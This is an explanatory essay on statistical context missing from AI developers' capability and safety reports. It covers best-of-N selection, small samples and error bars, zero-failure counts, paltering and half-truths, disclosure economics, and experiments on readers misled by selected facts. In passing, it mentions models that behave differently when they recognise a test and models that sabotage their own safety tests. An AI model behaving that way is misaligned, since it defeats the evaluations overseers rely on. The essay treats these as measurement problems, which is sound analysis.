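# True but misleading: missing statistical context in AI capability and safety reports

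## How a true number can mislead

Companies that develop large AI models publish most of their figures on what the models can do and how safely they behave in three kinds of document. They release a system card, which some call a model card or model report, with a new model to describe their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. A benchmark summary is a table or chart of benchmark scores, usually near the top of a launch announcement. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In a risk report, which is published periodically, the developer argues how large the risks from its models are.

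The developer's staff write nearly all of a capability or safety report, sometimes with passages from outside testers. Readers include customers choosing a model, journalists, investors, safety researchers, and officials who want to know whether a model is safe enough to be on the market. Anyone with the budget can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but only the developer knows how many internal tests it ran, under what settings, and which results it left out of the report.

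Readers therefore depend on the developer for statistical context, the facts they need to interpret a reported number: how many cases and attempts it covers, what it is being compared with, and how uncertain it is. Without those facts, a document can give readers a false belief even if every sentence in it is true.

### Forty tasks and two models

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 40 programming tasks. The model solves 18 of them (45%) with one attempt at each. It solves 26 (65%) when it gets five attempts at each and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The developer's old model solved 16 (40%) with one attempt at each. The launch announcement reads, "Scores 65%, up from 40%."

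Each part of that is true, but 20 of the 25 points come from the extra attempts, which the old model didn't get. With one attempt each, the new model scores 45% and the old model 40%, a gain of 5 points. Nobody knows what the old model would have scored with five attempts. If the extra attempts had let it solve eight more tasks, as they did for the new model, it would have scored 24 out of 40, or 60%.

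Best-of-N reporting (giving the best of N attempts, settings or model variants) has legitimate uses. The 65% may well matter to a programmer whose software can automatically check five candidate answers and keep the one that works, but the 45% is more relevant to someone who asks once and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The announcement is misleading because it compares results obtained under different conditions and gives the reader no way to notice.

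Then there is the question of how much the 5 points are worth. Forty tasks are a small sample of all the programming tasks the developer might have used, and another forty would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error, the usual measure of that chance variation, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a share p measured on n tasks. For the difference between two independent shares, the squared errors add up:

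√(0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/40) ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result, extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, which here is 22 points. The data are therefore consistent with the new model being anywhere from 17 points worse than the old one to 27 points better.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models attempted the same 40 tasks, comparing them task by task can narrow the interval, which is one reason to publish per-task results. But that comparison would still not support this claim. In the most favourable case, the new model solved all 16 tasks that the old one had solved, plus two more. The models then differ on only two tasks, and if they were equally capable, both tasks would favour the same model half the time.

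With the same scores, the developer would need about 750 tasks to narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, and 3,000 to narrow it to about 2.5. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models' scores, a 2-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often small enough to be due to chance. Models' outputs are also usually partly random, so running the same model again may change its score, sometimes by more than the published gap between it and a rival. The interval printed next to a score can also be too narrow, because standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as the simple ones developers typically report.

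None of this is hard to calculate, so difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving it out. The routines in the *evalci* library are decades old, and they work from the per-item table that evaluation software already produces. Yet error bars were still missing from traditional question-and-answer benchmarks when Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) appeared. Miller named two exceptions: Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

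### When the number is zero

Safety evaluations often find no failures. For example, a model may never try to get around its restrictions in 100 test runs. Even a count of zero has a margin of error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when p is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 100 runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%. For a model that handles a million comparable requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures daily.

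With one failure in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. A developer that reports one failure in 1,000 runs, which puts the rate below roughly 0.5%, has given better evidence of safety than a developer that reports none in 100, even though "no failures" sounds better. If a developer writes "we observed no failures" without giving n, readers can't calculate a limit.

Ten scenarios repeated ten times each are not 100 independent runs, because a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, and the scenarios it would fail may not be among the ten. The limit also applies only to use that resembles the test. It may not hold if the model recognises that it may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result.

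### What goes missing

The examples so far involve attempts, sample size and baseline. In developers' documents the missing context can be any of the following.

- The number of attempts. This includes attempts of a less visible kind, as when a developer tries eight prompts or trains several variants of a model and reports the best.
- The denominator, meaning how many tasks or runs stand behind a percentage, and which ones the developer excluded. If the developer in the example threw out six unsolved tasks as faulty after seeing the results, 18 out of 40 would become 18 out of 34, and 45% would become 53%.
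- The baseline, the result with which a score is compared. It may be an older model, a competitor's model or human experts, and an old or weak one makes any gain look larger.
- Uncertainty: a confidence interval, and how the developer calculated it.
- Elicitation and harness. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which gives it tools, instructions and limits. In a launch chart, generous elicitation flatters the developer's own model. In a test for dangerous abilities the bias runs the other way, since a low score reassures the reader even if a determined user could get much more out of the model.
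- Results not shown, such as benchmarks that the developer ran and left out, or passages it removed before publication (redactions).
- Whether the tested model is the one that the public gets. Developers sometimes test an early version, or one with more computing time than customers can buy.

### Lies, palters, half-truths and omissions

None of this is lying in the usual philosophical sense. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) starts from the most widely accepted definition, on which people lie when they make a statement to someone that they believe to be false, intending that the other person believe it. Whoever wrote "Scores 65%, up from 40%" believed both numbers, and so did not lie. The encyclopedia gives an example of how a true answer can still mislead. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend,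 this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

Mary's answer is a palter. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression, and illustrates it with an example that uses numbers. A recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants to keep her from bargaining hard. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people sent in résumés and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both figures are accurate, but the recruiter leaves out the one Claire needs, which is how many of the ten could do the job.

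Some writers reject the distinction between lies and palters, which mislead with true statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive stated message as a lie, and Paul Ekman holds that withholding information with intent to deceive can also be a lie. Keeping the distinction is more useful for AI reports because false scores and misleading true ones need different remedies. A fact-checker can catch a false score by comparing it with the record, but this check won't catch a palter because the reported score is accurate.

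Lawyers also distinguish half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it lacks a needed qualification. In a pure omission, the speaker "says nothing", in circumstances that give the silence no special significance, according to a U.S. Supreme Court definition quoted in a law firm's note on Mondaq. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors complained that a company had concealed how a new regulation would affect its subsidiary's business. The Court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. By the same distinction, an AI developer that publishes nothing on whether its model can help with cyberattacks commits a pure omission. If it writes that the model refused 99% of harmful requests but leaves out that all the requests were in English, it tells a half-truth. That statement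 may also be a palter, if the writer was using the true figure to mislead.

Cherry-picking means presenting true items chosen from a larger set so that they give a wrong impression of the whole set. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of kinds of media bias, gives an example. A conservative German newspaper reported a poll on the political leanings of ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper wrote that only half of those polled called ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% said they tended to the left. It left out the 19% who found them conservative. A careful reader could have noticed that something was missing, because poll answers should add up to 100% and the published shares did not. Benchmark results have no such known total, so a reader cannot tell from a chart with five benchmarks whether the developer ran five or fifty.

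The choice of time period can also be selective. *MithraDetective* (2020), which describes a tool for checking claims about trends, gives the example of statements early in the COVID-19 pandemic that the disease was easing. These statements were true in some states over a short enough period.

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, divide cherry-picking into overemphasis, which inflates minor facts, and underemphasis, which drops or slants crucial ones. Their system for finding dropped facts pools the sentences from all outlets that covered an event, estimates which are important, and lists the important ones that a given article lacks. Their later paper, *Filling the Blanks* (2026), extends the method to putting the missing statements back in. Both methods need several accounts of the same event, ideally from outlets with different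 biases. Only the developer reports on its internal tests, and it keeps the full results on its own servers, so the standard way of detecting underemphasis in the news cannot be applied to those tests unless outsiders obtain the results or rerun the tests.

### The dispute over the word "misinformation"

Misinformation research is an obvious place to look for an account of selective reporting, but researchers disagree on whether their subject includes accurate content. Much of the argument has been about one newspaper headline. In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, and whose death the authorities were investigating. The story was true, but nobody had evidence that the vaccine had killed him. More than 54 million people in the United States saw the article on Facebook.

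*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, treats the headline as a good example of misinformation. It defines misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", whatever its source or intention, and argues that the most problematic information is often not completely false. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, disagrees. In the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature first published in *Science*, he objects to the way people "sweep up everything into this term". In the same article, Jevin West of the University of Washington says that plenty of things are true and completely misleading, and that this is also a form of misinformation. West's colleague Kate Starbird thinks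 that looking at single items misses the point, since a disinformation campaign can work by amplifying selected pieces of news that are all or mostly true.

The philosopher Daniel Williams accepts that accurate content can mislead but does not want to call it misinformation. Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, compares skilled media commentators to defence lawyers, who cannot ignore the facts but arrange them to support a conclusion chosen in advance. On this view, the harm comes from how the facts are arranged, so a search for false claims will miss it.

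A committee of the US National Academies takes a middle position in *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). It defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence. It calls misleading but true information "definitionally adjacent", and requires evidence that people are in fact misled, not just a researcher's opinion that they might be. Its example is a 2022 *Washington Post* headline saying that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was correct, largely because the most vulnerable people were overwhelmingly vaccinated. The headline spread fast among opponents of vaccination, which the committee took as a sign that they read it as implying that vaccines do not work, and this implied claim is the misinformation.

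Most of the 150 academics covered in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023) chose a definition that includes misleading information. 43% defined misinformation as false and misleading information, and another 30% chose the same wording with the condition that people spread it unintentionally. Only 11% chose false information alone. The academics agreed less about examples. Clickbait headlines counted as misinformation for 65% of computational scientists and 54% of psychologists, but only 22% of political scientists.

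The definition of misinformation also affects how big the problem looks. An earlier study cited in the Pulitzer Center article found that fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. The share would be far larger under a definition that included the *Tribune* headline. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue more generally that the way researchers define misinformation influences their results and the practical conclusions they draw.

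For reports on AI models, the broad definition of misinformation has the advantage of covering the cases that matter, since outright false scores are not the main worry. But Nyhan's objection still applies. A word that covers both an invented papal endorsement and a chart without error bars tells readers little about either, and most will hear it as an accusation. The National Academies' definition is also hard to apply to a developer's unpublished test results. It measures claims against accepted scientific evidence, and there is none for these results because the people who would have to accept them have not seen them. *Misinformed about misinformation* asks researchers to state the assumptions behind calling some content misleading and some audience misled. For a benchmark chart or a safety claim, five questions can make those assumptions clear without settling what "misinformation" means.

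### Five questions for judging a case

1. Is each statement true? If one is false, the case is one of error or lying, and a correction will deal with it.
2. Did the developer pick the result from a larger set? In the invented example it did, since the new model had two scores and the announcement used the higher.
3. Is the pick unrepresentative? A developer that ran twelve benchmarks and shows five has selected, but if the average gain on the five is about the same as on all twelve, the selection does little harm.
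4. Can the reader see the rest? A footnote saying "best of five attempts; one attempt: 45%" would repair much of the announcement.
5. Does the reader come away with a wrong belief? A specialist who expects best-of-five scores in launch charts may not, while a journalist may.

The fourth question is harder than it looks, because a developer can disclose its selection rule and still hide that it chose the rule to suit the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated system to decide otherwise, for instance on a loan. A provider has several valid explanations to choose from, and the one that ranks first under its real criterion, the fewest changes, involves the person's gender. To avoid showing that explanation, the provider finds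 another reasonable criterion, a measure of overall distance, that ranks a harmless one first, and discloses that criterion as its rule. An auditor who checks the explanation against the stated rule finds that it complies. A developer could do the same with a benchmark chart by choosing "established coding benchmarks" as its category after seeing which scores were good. The reader therefore needs to know both what the rule is and when the developer fixed it.

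Answering the fifth question requires experiments on readers. It is also unsettled whether a statement must actually deceive someone to count as paltering. Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser, who brought the term into the modern discussion, say it must, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises them for this requirement.

The five questions don't cover intent. Paltering, as philosophers use the word, involves an intention to mislead, and Jaradat and colleagues include "deliberate" in their definition of cherry-picking. But a team that leaves out the number of attempts because it was in a hurry misleads its readers just as much as one that does so on purpose. The National Academies left intent out of their definition because it belongs to the person who spreads the information and is very difficult to establish. Van der Linden and colleagues add that motive is often hard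 to prove without legal or historical documentation. An outsider needs the full table of results to find out whether a score misleads, but would usually need internal emails or testimony to show that someone meant it to. Intent does matter for blame and for deciding a fair penalty. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Paltering*, argue that harmful paltering, once established, deserves sanctions at least as stiff as those for lying.

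## Theory: what readers can infer from silence

Sanctions for misleading true statements would matter less if readers could protect themselves. Two economists argued in 1981 that buyers can do this by treating missing news as bad, provided they know that the seller would gladly publish good news. A seller who expects this gains nothing by keeping quiet. Economists call the result unravelling, because each seller who discloses makes silence harder for the rest to keep up. The logic is sound, but it depends on assumptions that AI developers' reports meet only in part.

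### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller cannot lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have promised at least seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

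Test results can unravel in the same way. Suppose many developers each have one result between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Readers know that every developer has a result, and every developer wants readers to think its result is as high as possible.

1. Readers begin by assuming that a silent developer is average, and estimate its result at 50. Every developer with a result above 50 then does better by publishing.
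2. The silent developers now have results between 0 and 50, which average 25. Once readers realise this, developers with results between 25 and 50 publish too.
3. The estimate for silence drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards zero. In the end only a developer with the worst possible result has no reason to publish.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has data about a product and may conceal any of it but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, he conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. He can always report everything, so his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. They must therefore match what the full data would give. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme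 skepticism".

The result does not depend on competition or on buyers' experience with the seller. Grossman derives it for a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once, where one would expect the most deception. He concludes that when disclosure costs nothing, a ban on lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. He thinks such a law could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would publish so much irrelevant material that buyers could no longer work out the product's quality.

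This is a serious argument against disclosure rules, so its assumptions need to be explicit:

- Sellers do not lie, because buyers can check any statement cheaply.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information, and know what to ask about.
- Buyers and sellers agree on which results are good.
- Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told them.

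Both economists saw weaknesses in their arguments. Grossman warns readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, and concedes in a footnote that disclosure laws seem useful when buyers don't know what to ask. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a seller who has a random number of observations that the buyer cannot verify, but does not do so himself.

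### When the developer may have no result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considers information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move a firm's share price without changing its future earnings. Dye argues that managers hold back such information because investors cannot tell whether a manager has any, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

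Suppose again that developers' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that each developer has no result with probability q, perhaps because it never ran the test. A developer without a result cannot prove that it has none, and readers know only the value of q. A developer with a result publishes it if it is higher than readers' estimate for a silent developer, so that estimate is the cut-off, c.

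Silence now has two possible causes. With probability q the developer has no result, and the best estimate of what it would have scored is 50. With probability (1−q)c/100 it has a result below c, and such results average c/2. Readers' estimate for silence is the weighted average of the two:

c = [50q + (1−q)(c/100)(c/2)] / [q + (1−q)(c/100)]

Solving this equation gives c = 100 × √q/(1+√q). The total probability of silence works out at exactly √q.

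With q = 0.25, the cut-off is 33 and developers are silent half the time. Half of the silent developers have no result, and the other half are hiding one that averages about 17. Even a slight doubt about whether a result exists creates a lot of cover:

| Chance that there is no result (q) | Results withheld | How often developers are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Never |
| 1% | Below 9 | 10% |
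| 10% | Below 24 | 32% |
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 71% |

In the second row, only one developer in a hundred lacks a result, yet one in ten is silent.

Readers in this model are right on average, since 33 is the correct estimate for a silent developer when q is 0.25, but they still lose information. An official who wants to stop any model that scores below 10 cannot tell such a model from one that scores 30, or from one that nobody tested. Honest developers that did not run the test are also worse off, because readers estimate their models' scores at 33 when those models would have scored 50 on average.

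### Readers who do not discount for silence

Unravelling also stops if some readers ignore what is missing. Suppose every developer has a result, but half the readers assume a silent developer has the average score of 50. The other half are fully sceptical. If developers care about the average estimate across all readers, they withhold results below 33, the same cut-off as with a 25% chance of no result. For a share s of trusting readers, the cut-off is 100s/(1+s). The sceptics correctly estimate that silent developers average about 17, which the trusting readers overestimate by 33 points.

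Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The theory predicts that senders will disclose voluntarily, but in the experiment they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

The players' stated beliefs help to explain why. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own stated beliefs, so their mistakes came from those beliefs. Many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

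That condition matters for AI reports, whose readers rarely get such feedback. Someone who draws no conclusion from a test missing from a system card will seldom learn the result later. Being sceptical is also harder with a long document, where the reader must first notice that something is missing, than in a simple game, where the player is waiting for one piece of information.

### The best of N

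A developer can also stay silent about some of its attempts. Suppose it tests N variants of a model on a benchmark and publishes only the highest score. If the variants all have the same true score μ, each measured score is μ plus noise. Assume the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

The highest score is below a given value only if all N scores are below it. If the chance of this is F for one score, it is F to the power N for the highest. Averaging over that distribution gives

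expected highest score = μ + σ × e(N), where e(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z, and the integral runs over all values of z. The factor e(N) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100, so the first ten variants add more to it than the next ninety.

On a benchmark of 400 tasks, the score of a model with a true level of 50% has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If several variants all have this true level, the best of ten will score about 53.8% on average, and the best of 27 about 55%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around 55% runs from 50.1% to 59.9%, which just excludes the true level. Error bars do not correct for selection unless they are calculated to account for the number of variants tested.

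The effect is smaller if all the variants attempt the same 400 tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score together and that shared luck does not affect which variant scores best. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of ten overstates the true level by 2.7 points instead of 3.8. The effect is also smaller if the variants really differ in quality, as they may, since that is usually why a developer makes several. If their true levels vary as much as the noise does, half of the winner's lead over the average is real, and its score exceeds its own true level by 1.09σ rather than 1.54σ.

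A reader who knows N and σ can correct for most of this inflation. For example, if 53.8% was the best of ten scores from near-identical variants, the reader can subtract the expected inflation of 3.8 points and estimate the true score at 50%. Without N, the reader can't tell whether to subtract nothing, 3.8 points, or 5 points or more. The developer can also make the correction unnecessary by testing the winning variant once more on new tasks and publishing that score, whatever it is. Private testing on Chatbot Arena has given some developers the opportunity to pick the best-scoring of several variants.

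### Selection that readers expect

Milgrom has a second model, closer to a launch chart, in which the buyer can take in only k of the seller's N observations. In equilibrium the seller shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer's chart shows five results that average 80, the lowest of them 60, and that hidden results are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. The average over all the tests is 80 if the developer ran only those five, but from the same chart the reader should estimate about 51 if it ran twelve and about 43 if it ran twenty.

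Readers who know how much selection there was may lose very little. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who collects k observations and shows the n highest to an evaluator, who must decide, for example, whether to approve a new treatment. The evaluator knows k and allows for it. If the researcher shows one observation and the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator decides better when that observation is the highest of k than when it is a single random one.

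Selection can help the evaluator when the noise is normal. The best of ten scores is too high on average, but it varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 0.59σ, so it is a more precise measurement once the evaluator subtracts the known excess. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best of ten varies about 1.24 times as much as a single draw, and selection hurts the evaluator. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Taking the best of k adds only a constant, log k, to the noise, which the evaluator can subtract, leaving them no better or worse informed. The researcher has then done extra work for no gain, which Di Tillio and colleagues call a "rat race". Such a researcher would be better off with a binding commitment not to collect extra observations, or to disclose them. AI developers could have the same interest in a common rule on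 reporting attempts, if their readers were sceptical enough to discount every unexplained high score.

The finding is only a limited defence of selective charts, because it compares one selected score with one random score, not with the full set. In the normal example, the average of all ten scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32σ, so a reader who can handle ten numbers should still want them. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected sample can remain better than a random one. But if the researcher shows only observations above a fixed threshold, the evaluator is worse off under normal noise, even when the evaluator knows the threshold. A developer selects this way when it reports only the benchmarks that improved by at least five points.

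*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners that learn about individual customers or voters and choose what to tell each of them. It shows that both sides can benefit. For instance, a salesperson with time for only one fact may help a programmer by choosing the coding score. The paper also finds that privacy laws requiring firms to get consent before collecting personal information help when competition is weak or lopsided, when the audience is unwary, and when firms can charge different customers different prices. Otherwise the laws have unintended harmful effects. The model fits a sales pitch better than a system card, which is the same for everyone, but like the laboratory game, it supports the view that selective disclosure does much less harm to people who expect it.

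### Which assumptions hold for AI reports

Checking is easiest when the benchmark is public and the model has been released, because competitors can rerun the test and have a strong incentive to publish an embarrassing score that the developer left out. The unravelling argument has some force for these results. If a launch chart omits a well-known coding benchmark, the model's score was probably unimpressive, because the developer very likely ran the test. Readers can draw a similar conclusion when a test in the previous model's system card is missing from the new one. They can also infer that "over 60%" means barely over 60%.

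Internal tests are closer to Dye's model, because the list of them is usually private. If an outsider finds no result on whether a model sabotages its own safety tests, for example, they cannot tell whether the result was bad or the developer never tested for it. They may not even know that such a test exists, and Grossman thought disclosure laws could be useful in that situation.

Developers also have a legitimate reason to redact some material, because a detailed account of how a model helped to plan a biological attack could help an attacker. This has much the same effect as a higher q, since readers can't easily tell developers who redact for safety from those who redact to avoid embarrassment.

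The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good news is also doubtful. A high score on a hacking test impresses a company that wants to find flaws in its own software, but it alarms a regulator. If the score is missing, the company may suspect that the model is weak, while the regulator may suspect that it is dangerous. They cannot both be right, and publishing a score that reassures one would disappoint the other. It is clearer whether a high refusal rate or a high number of factual errors is good or bad, so silence about those results is easier to interpret.

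The private list of tests is the easiest of these obstacles to remove. Before running each test, a developer could publish its name, its date and the number of variants planned. Readers could then count every missing score against the developer. Clinical trial registration works similarly, by making a trial's existence public before anyone knows the outcome. Publishing the list would bring q close to zero for the listed tests without requiring the developer to publish any scores, but it would protect only readers who check the list and draw the sceptical conclusion.

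## Experiments on readers given selected facts

In Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, receivers only had to judge what it meant when a sender disclosed nothing, and many were still not sceptical enough. A launch chart is harder to read sceptically because it gives true figures that suggest a conclusion. In experiments with news articles, headlines and negotiations, true but selected statements often misled people about as much as lies did.

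### Selected facts against fabrications

Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, compared falsehoods with selected facts in a randomised experiment. They had large language models write news articles with either a positive or a negative slant. Some articles contained only factual statements from mainstream coverage, selected to fit the slant. Others exaggerated the facts, and others made them up. The falsehoods had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts.

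Published false stories usually differ from published true ones in topic, style and publisher as well as accuracy. Machine-written articles let the researchers change slant and accuracy separately, but the result holds only for the fabrications the models wrote. Bolder fabrications might have influenced readers more, or readers might have stopped believing them.

The finding that lies had "no larger" effect than selected facts also needs a confidence interval. The abstract gives neither an interval nor a sample size, so readers can't tell how big an advantage for lies the experiment could have missed. Still, a modest advantage would hardly change the practical lesson, since the selected facts themselves had a large effect.

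### Exposure and the 46-fold gap

Jennifer Allen had already studied the question outside the laboratory, with Duncan Watts and David Rand. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, they estimated how much links on Facebook lowered Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. They combined each headline's effect on the people who saw it with the number of people who saw it.

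VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two survey experiments that supplied the first quantity. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered the stated intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot between pieces, and falsehood alone did not make a piece effective.

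In the other experiment, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was good or bad for people's health. Only the health rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones, but falsity had no significant effect after controlling for suggested harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

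The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links in their Facebook data, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They weighted each prediction by the number of users who viewed the link. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered predicted intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user, across about 233 million US users. Flagged content lowered them by 0.05 points, about one forty-sixth as much.

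Per view, the flagged links were more persuasive, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views in the data, or 0.3%. Spread over 233 million users, that is about one view for every 27 people. If each view causes a loss of 1.5 points, the average loss per user is roughly 1.5/27, or about 0.06 points, which is close to the published figure. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The article did state that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the story.

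The 2.28 points are a prediction about intentions, which the researchers extrapolated from 130 headlines to thousands of others. They did not observe who got vaccinated. The total also depends on how the effects of repeated views add up, which is hard to learn from an experiment that shows each person one headline. The researchers roughly estimate that 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. Since 2.28% of 233 million is about 5.3 million, this estimate presumably allows for people who would have intended to get vaccinated but not done so.

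Unflagged links were also not necessarily accurate, because fact-checkers did not rule on every link. The flagged group included items they had rated as out of context or partly true, as well as false ones. Sites with a reputation for low credibility received 5.1% of all views, roughly sixteen times as many as the flagged links, so most of what people saw from those sites carried no flag, and some of it was probably false. Most of the estimated harm did come from mainstream outlets, but two summaries overstate the findings in their headlines. CIDRAP describes the posts as "truthful", and Penn Engineering describes the content as "factual" in the headline of *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

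The 46-fold gap is not an argument against fact-checking either. The paper, as quoted by VaccineNation, attributes the low exposure to flagged links partly to Facebook, which deliberately showed them to fewer people. Fact-checking may therefore be why false claims did little damage, and no one was checking for claims that were true but misleading. The data also cover only links, so they miss any false claims that spread through photos, videos and text posts.

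Allen's other example in the Penn Engineering article is a missing denominator. The most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was real, but its headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Negotiators who mislead with the truth

Unlike the two studies by Allen and her colleagues, the research by Rogers and colleagues covers the people who mislead as well as the people who are misled. It consists of two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation. In the first pilot, 100 people read definitions of lies, palters and omissions and then classified nine examples, getting 7.9 right on average. They recognised palters as easily as lies and omissions.

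The second pilot asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how they negotiated. Of these, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, 57% said they misled by omission and 21% said they lied outright. When they paltered, 32% thought they were being honest, compared with 5% when they lied. These rates are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

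People are more willing to palter than to lie, even when paltering is less likely to earn them money. In one experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and they received a real $1 bonus if the sale went through. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a sale. One group could instead lie, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% did so. The other group could palter by saying that the car ran smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. This raised the chance only to 60%, but 71% chose it.

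The best evidence on how well paltering works comes from a face-to-face experiment. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land worth far more for commercial building than for homes. A research assistant played a buyer who planned to build commercially. When the student asked about the planned use, the buyer told the truth, lied, or gave a true but misleading answer such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

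| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who expected commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price they would accept | $53.6m | $46.5m | $45.2m |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Buyer's honesty, rated after learning the truth (1–7) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter lowered the price by about $7 million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $5 million to $10 million. The palter and the lie did not differ significantly in their effect, but with so few students, this is weak evidence that the effects are equal. The interval for the difference runs from a $1.3 million advantage for the palter to a $3.7 million advantage for the lie. The trust ratings are just as important for readers of any report, because until the students learned the truth, they trusted the buyer who had misled them as much as the honest one.

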